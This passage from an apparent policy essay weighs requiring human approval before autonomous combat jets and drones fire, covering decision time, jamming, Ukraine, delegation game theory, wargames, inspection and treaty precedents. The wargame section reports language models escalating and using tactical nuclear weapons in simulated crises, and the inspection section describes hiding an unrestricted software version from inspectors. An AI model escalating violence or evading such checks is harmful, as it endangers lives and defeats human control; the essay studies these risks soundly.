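The person needs enough time to decide, but time alone does not prevent mistakes. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. It cites research, including a study of drivers in automated cars, suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to grasp a situation and gain little after seven. Beyond visual range, jets could often wait five seconds. ARI says the Tornado's attackers had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry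 found that they had a minute and still fired. Even if the operator did nothing, a delay could give the software time to correct itself, which would probably have helped the Tornado.

The person approving an attack also needs information that is independent of the software's conclusion. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that AI narrows people's judgement by choosing and ranking what they see. For a CCA, independent information might be a list of civil flights, a second aircraft's sensor or a radio call to the unknown pilot. Somebody also has to pass it on. David Carlson, the captain of a smaller ship near the Vincennes, had judged Flight 655 to be an airliner, but he said nothing because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better view.

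Training matters because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. A general told Hawley's laboratory that a Patriot crew might wait through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom for one minute of panic. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they know when the system tends to fail, and considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". An air force could mix false targets into ordinary exercises and record how many its operators refuse to attack. If they approve nearly all of them, the air force will know that human approval is preventing few mistaken attacks.

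Finally, the operator must be free to refuse an attack. If the operator does not respond, the weapon should not fire, and an operator who refuses in good faith should not have to fear for their career. Operators also need a manageable workload, because a pilot directing eight jets has little time to question the attacks they propose. The freedom to refuse an attack need not include the freedom to overrule software that advises against one. The safest rule would require both the operator and the software to agree, so that a frightened crew could not fire at an aircraft the software had recognised as an airliner. But this rule would also let more real enemies escape, which commanders may not accept when their own ship is the target.

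### Which arguments would better software weaken?

The argument that software can't tell civilians from fighters depends on error rates, and it will weaken if those rates fall in realistic tests. The same goes for most precautions. Arkin's case for delegation also depends on error rates, so it remains a prediction until somebody shows that software does better than people. Better software could also weaken the practical case for having a person approve every shot, because it would make fewer mistakes and people would probably catch a smaller share of them.

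Software may learn to predict civilian deaths very well, but somebody still has to decide how many are too many for a given military gain. A commander could decide that in advance for a small area and a short time, but a decision covering a whole country for a week would be much less credible.

The question of who is responsible remains even when errors are rare. If a weapon kills one airliner's passengers in a decade, their families will still want to know who answers for it. But governments could deal with much of this problem by naming a responsible officer before every mission and keeping records of what the software did, without requiring approval of each shot.

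The dignity argument would apply even if the software made no mistakes. People who accept it should say whether they would still require human approval if that led to more wrongful deaths. Suppose jets that chose their own targets wrongly killed 10 people in a war, and jets that waited for a person's approval wrongly killed 20. Anyone who wants a limit only to prevent mistakes should then drop it, while those who want it for the sake of dignity would have to justify the ten additional deaths.

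## Could a hard limit hold in war?

Governments that accept the case for a hard limit might still drop it once they started losing aircraft because of it. A rule that a person must approve each target could probably hold in peacetime and in much of air combat, because most engagements leave time for approval. A side that was losing and had its data links jammed would find the rule much harder to follow, and its enemy would struggle to prove a violation.

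### Seconds and minutes

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave the best-known version of the speed argument at the Reagan National Defense Forum on 2 December 2023: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, he accepted that people could supervise the software but thought that anyone who tried to intervene would also lose.

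Kendall's 2023 remark is best read as a prediction about future fights. The Air Force's account of it contains no timings, and Kendall did not run the service as if the prediction were already true. In July 2024 he said Air Force policy was to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, according to Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024). In July 2026 he said that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it", but only if the Air Force is confident of that (Military Times (2026)).

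He has since pointed to his own flight in the X-62A as evidence of what AI can do. The flight tested three versions of the software in about 10 to 12 situations, all within visual range, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In F-16 Dogfight, AI and Human Pilots Are ‘Roughly an Even Fight’*. A dogfight leaves very little time to choose when to fire, but a person can approve the opponent as a target before it starts and let software fly the aircraft and decide when to fire.

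The table estimates how long a person would have in different engagements, using made-up but plausible speeds and distances.

| Engagement | Time available | When a person could approve |
|---|---|---|
| A missile is 20 km away, flying at 1,000 metres a second | 20 seconds | Before the mission, for missile defence in general |
| An enemy crosses the gunsight in a dogfight | About a second | Before the dogfight, for that opponent |
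| A fighter is 150 km away, closing at 600 metres a second, and the jet should fire by 60 km | 2.5 minutes | During the approach |
| A bomber is 300 km away, flying at 250 metres a second, and must not come within 100 km | 13 minutes | During the approach |
| The target is a bridge | Hours or days | Before take-off |

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institute, similarly divides autonomous systems by speed. It classes missile defence as working at machine speed, and loitering weapons, which circle while they look for a target, as slow enough for people to stay involved.

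Even when there is time for a human to approve a shot, the delay helps the opponent. Suppose two fighters fly straight at each other at 300 metres a second each, and both can fire from 60 kilometres with missiles that fly at 1,000 metres a second. If one fires immediately, its missile hits the other after about 46 seconds. If the other waited ten seconds for approval before firing, its missile arrives about five seconds after the first, so both jets are lost. If it waited more than 46 seconds, it never fires. In reality, the first to fire could also turn away sooner, which is a big advantage. But if a controller approved the target when the jets were 100 kilometres apart, the approval would come more than a minute before either could fire and would not delay the shot.

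A large number of targets is a more serious problem than a fast target. If 40 drones approach at the bomber's speed, one controller who judges them one at a time has 20 seconds for each. More controllers would help, and so would approving the whole group as a target, provided that the drones are one group and no airliner is nearby.

### When the link goes dead

Jamming is a harder problem, because no amount of time helps if the question can't reach the controller. The jet then has to abandon the attack or continue it without the controller.

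A jammer drowns out the controller's signal with a stronger one. If both transmit evenly in all directions, the strength of the signal compared with the jamming at the jet is

(*P*꜀ / *P*ⱼ) × (*d*ⱼ / *d*꜀)²

where *P*꜀ and *P*ⱼ are the power of the controller's transmitter and of the jammer, and *d*꜀ and *d*ⱼ are their distances from the jet. Say the two have equal power, and the jet is 20 kilometres ahead of its controller and 100 kilometres from the jammer. The controller's signal is 25 times stronger. If the jet flies 80 kilometres further while the controller stays behind, the jamming is 25 times stronger. Directional antennas help the controller a lot, but a jammer on the ground can have far more power than a fighter's radio.

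The formula shows why a controller in a nearby fighter can keep the link working for longer, though at more risk to the pilot. An approval is also a very short message, so a radio can send "yes, track 14" slowly and repeatedly through jamming that would block video. The evidence the controller needs to judge the target is much harder to send.

An air force might even cut a drone's link to the ground on purpose. In *Autonomous UAS*, a paper for the Air Force's staff college, Palmer (2010) points out that hackers can't get at a drone without one. Insurgents in Iraq had watched video from American drones with $26 software, though they never took control of a drone. But Palmer adds that without the link, the Air Force would lose the ability to call off a strike.

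If jamming stops a share *q* of attacks and a hard limit means those jets have to go home, the air force needs 1/(1 − *q*) times as many sorties to make the same number of attacks. If jamming stops 10% of attacks, it needs 11% more sorties, which a government could accept for the sake of a rule it believed in. Losing half the attacks doubles the number of sorties needed, and losing 90% multiplies it by ten. An enemy who knew about the limit would also have a good reason to buy more jammers.

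Before giving up the rule, the air force could have controllers approve particular targets before the jets enter the jammed area. The jammer could be first on the list of approved targets, since its transmissions reveal its position. Approving targets in advance works well against an airfield but badly against fighters that take off after the link is lost.

### What the drones in Ukraine show

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of what armed forces do under heavy jamming. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and most of these drones are useless without a link to an operator. A strike by one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

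The usual response to jamming has been to automate only part of the drone's work. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that people still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. If the operator picked the target, the drone is homing on it, so a rule that a person must approve each target would allow this. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack.

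In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described a test that went much further. He said that ten drones had cut their own links near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no person involved in the decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says Ukraine's government hasn't confirmed this. Ukraine bans drones from choosing human targets by themselves in the final stage of an attack, but Tom's Hardware reports that officials were discussing looser rules with defence companies.

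Russia may be less constrained. CSIS writes that nobody has truly fielded full autonomy and that Russia's V2U drone is the closest anyone has come, but later in the same article it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". It is unclear from the evidence which is right. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI might be taking the lead in battlefield decisions by 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

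After more than four years of war, the Russian and Ukrainian armies still seem to rely mostly on people to choose targets, despite strong reasons to delegate. This is some evidence that a hard limit could hold. But Ukraine's own rule is under pressure, and people may still be in control partly because the software isn't good enough yet.

Small drones are also a poor guide to combat jets. A one-way drone that loses its link near the target will be lost whether or not it attacks, so its owner gives up nothing by letting it continue. A CCA can fly home and be used again, so its owner gives up less by obeying the rule. A jet also carries larger weapons over longer distances, so its mistakes could be far worse than a small drone's, and it is more likely to meet airliners.

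### Why each side might delegate

Kendall worried in 2024 that adversaries would ignore the limits the United States accepted. He told Breaking Defense that the more stressful the fighting became, "the more inclined they’ll be to relax their constraints". American commanders would feel the same stress, and Small Wars Journal warns that units might start removing people from the decision because it seems necessary, before anyone in Washington has approved it.

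A simple game shows how two countries could both delegate and both regret it. The numbers are invented, and higher is better for country A. Country B faces the same choice.

| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 3 | 1 |
| A delegates | 4 | 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by delegating. B reasons the same way, so both delegate and get 2 points each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3. Mutual restraint scores higher because delegation on both sides creates a danger that doesn't exist when only one side delegates. One country's jets might mistake a decoy for a missile launch and fire, and the other's would fire back within seconds. Several aircraft could be shot down before either side's commander knew that a fight had begun.

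Arms control rests on the idea that enemies can share an interest of this kind, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain. Countries also meet more than once. Suppose a country that delegates in secret gains for *k* years, until its rival finds out and delegates too, for good. Restraint is still the better choice for both if

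*δ*ᵏ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5

where *δ*, between 0 and 1, is how much a government cares about next year compared with this one. At 0.9, restraint can survive even if cheating stays hidden for six years. At 0.6, the rival has to find out within a year. Below 0.5, restraint fails even then. A government that expects to lose the war by winter cares very little about next year, so a limit that was stable in peacetime could collapse within weeks.

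The result also depends on how useful delegation is. If A's jets sometimes shot down their own side, delegating while B did not might be worth 2.5 to A instead of 4. A would then do best to keep human approval as long as it believed B was keeping it too, and the two countries would mainly need to reassure each other. Which game is more realistic depends on error rates and combat results that no air force has published.

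### Escalation in war games

The claim that machines could start or widen a war rests mostly on war games. The best-known comes from the research organisation RAND. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, who led the work, describes a future in which China dominates its region while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to counterbalance it, and everyone has autonomous weapons.

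In a wargame recounted by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, Japan and the United States set their warships' missile defences to fully automatic during an exercise, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When that failed, China's forces sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine. China fired missiles at their fleets, and people died on both sides.

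RAND concluded from the game that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. Judging by the sequence of moves, confusion over the purpose of the Chinese AI's actions and the ease of attacking uncrewed vehicles seem to have mattered at least as much. The automatic missile defences didn't provoke any escalation, and the players on the American and Japanese side decided to sink the submarine themselves. A single game also can't show whether the same players would have avoided war without the machines.

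CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* criticises such games for illustrating fears without testing them. In 2023 its researchers ran an experiment with 29 people, each with at least ten years of national security experience. All faced the same crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, whose moves the researchers had scripted. Some players, chosen at random, received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI, while the rest were left uncertain about it. The estimate made no statistically significant difference to how players first responded, and more than 60% in each group mixed diplomacy or other tools with military ones.

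This is weak evidence that AI is harmless. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably have detected only a very large difference, such as 25% of one group choosing an option and 75% of the other. It also varied what people knew about a rival's AI, not whether weapons needed approval.

More recent games have language models as the players. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which all five models tested tended to escalate. In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated nuclear crises, according to League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). But when League and Dawson, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran their own game, the models found ways out of the crisis and used nuclear weapons only after one side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its terms. League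 and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell what made the difference. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a game about Taiwan, people escalated while the AI played defensively.

These games are more relevant to software that would direct a campaign than to a jet waiting to fire. A government considering a hard limit would need a comparison of the same crisis with and without human approval of each shot, and none of the games made one.

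### Keeping pilots out of danger

Uncrewed jets save lives on the side that uses them. Iran shot down an American F-15E on 2 April 2026, and the rescue of its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS. Nobody would have mounted that operation for a drone. According to Palmer, NATO lost only two crewed aircraft in more than 30,000 sorties over Yugoslavia in 1999. It also lost 25 drones, partly because commanders sent them where they would not send pilots. The public hardly noticed the drone losses.

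That indifference could make a crisis easier to contain. In 2017 the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and told them that another country had shot down an American aircraft. For three teams, the aircraft had carried a crew of four, all of whom had died. All three approved strikes, and two also sent troops into enemy territory. The teams that had lost a drone were much more restrained, according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019). Seven teams is a small sample, but Wong found something similar in the RAND game, which changed completely once people had died.

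The same indifference could also make leaders more willing to use force. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation written in 2023, uses a mathematical model of two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is certain. The dissertation also found that robots made no significant difference to Russians' support for an intervention, which counts against the idea that voters will back any war without casualties.

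Drones can make each use of force less likely to escalate while also making leaders more willing to use force. Imagine ten crises. With crewed jets, leaders use force in two of them, and each use has a 30% chance of growing into a larger war, for an average of 0.6 larger wars. If drones cut that chance to 10% but leaders use force in five crises, the average falls to 0.5. If they use force in eight, it rises to 0.8. Nobody knows the real numbers. According to The Forge, an Australian defence website, losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crew, but the effect on risk-taking is an open question.

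A jet that waits for human approval also has nobody aboard, so none of this is a strong argument against a hard limit. The limit puts people at risk only if the controller has to fly close behind the jet to keep the link working.

### What an inspector could see

A country that kept its promise would want to know whether its rival had done the same. Inspectors have had ways to find this out for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them, the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

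Two CCAs can have identical hardware even if only one needs approval to fire. The difference may be one line of code or one setting, like the switch on Kendall's Hawk battery. A government could show inspectors the strict version and load the other one after they left. Software is so easy to copy and hide that efforts to detect misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly hopeful about monitoring AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, if governments prepare well in advance. Such monitoring helps much less with a fighter, because its computer fits inside the jet.

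A physical lock would be easier to inspect than software. A simple device between the computer and the missile could block the firing signal until it receives a code from a person. American nuclear weapons have had coded locks for decades. Inspectors could understand the device without understanding the neural network or learning how the jet finds its targets. Mechanics could remove it in a war, but removing it from every jet would take longer than a software update and be harder to keep secret.

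Another remedy is to record every engagement, including what the sensors showed, who approved the shot and when. Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a link may leave no operator logs or video, but a CCA that returns could bring back its own records. To make them hard to alter, its computer could give each record a digital fingerprint calculated partly from the previous fingerprint, so that changing one record would change every later fingerprint. The air force would deposit the fingerprints with a neutral body after each mission and show the records only in a dispute.

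This would prove that nobody had rewritten the records since the deposit, but not that they were true when deposited, because software could enter an approval that no person had given. Jets that crashed would leave gaps, and governments would be reluctant to reveal what their sensors can see. The records would probably work best inside one country, for its own investigators and courts.

The enemy might learn more from the jets' behaviour. If it had jammed every link to the jets for an hour and they were still attacking aircraft that had only just taken off, nobody could have approved those targets individually. But the enemy would get this evidence only after the attacks, and it would have to convince others that no signal had got through.

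Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and point to *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. For example, two air forces could tell each other how their jets respond when a link fails. This could keep a government from delegating decisions to machines because of a false rumour about the other side, though it wouldn't stop a government that intended to cheat.

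### Lasers and landmines

The ban on blinding lasers is the more encouraging precedent. It is part of the same UN convention under which governments have been discussing autonomous weapons. Governments adopted the ban in 1995, before any army depended on such lasers, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined it. No army is publicly known to have widely used blinding lasers since. But armies gave up little, because the ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. They may still use lasers to dazzle people, measure distances and damage sensors.

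The landmine treaty required more of its members. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a ban on anti-personnel mines, which their victims set off, and membership eventually reached 166. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, according to ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Finland followed. Poland's departure took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

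The drafters of the Mine Ban Treaty tried to prevent wartime exits by requiring six months' notice and barring a country from leaving while it is fighting a war. Ukraine, which was at war, instead announced that it was "suspending" the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow suspension (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*), but they had no way to make Ukraine comply.

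| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Jets that choose their own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a ban costs an army | Little | A cheap way to slow an invasion | Possibly a great deal under heavy jamming |
| Are the United States, Russia and China bound? | Yes | No | No |
| How a breach would show | Blinded soldiers | Mines in the ground | Perhaps not at all |
| Time needed to start again | Months or years | Months or years | Perhaps days, if the software is ready |

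On every row, jets that choose their own targets look more like mines than like lasers, or look worse than mines. This suggests that a hard limit would be most likely to fail for countries that border a stronger rival that has not accepted it.

Yet about 160 countries remain in the mine treaty, and for years it seems to have influenced even the United States, which never joined. Abramson writes that American forces used banned mines only once after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002, and that the United States made no new ones. Weaker restraint may already be killing and injuring more people. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use and production to a total of at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020.

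American restraint on landmines depended on policy, though, and each president could change it. On 2 December 2025, Pete Hegseth cancelled the Biden-era limits in a memo, and commanders may now decide where to lay mines that later disarm themselves. The Air Force could drop its promise about CCA shots just as easily.
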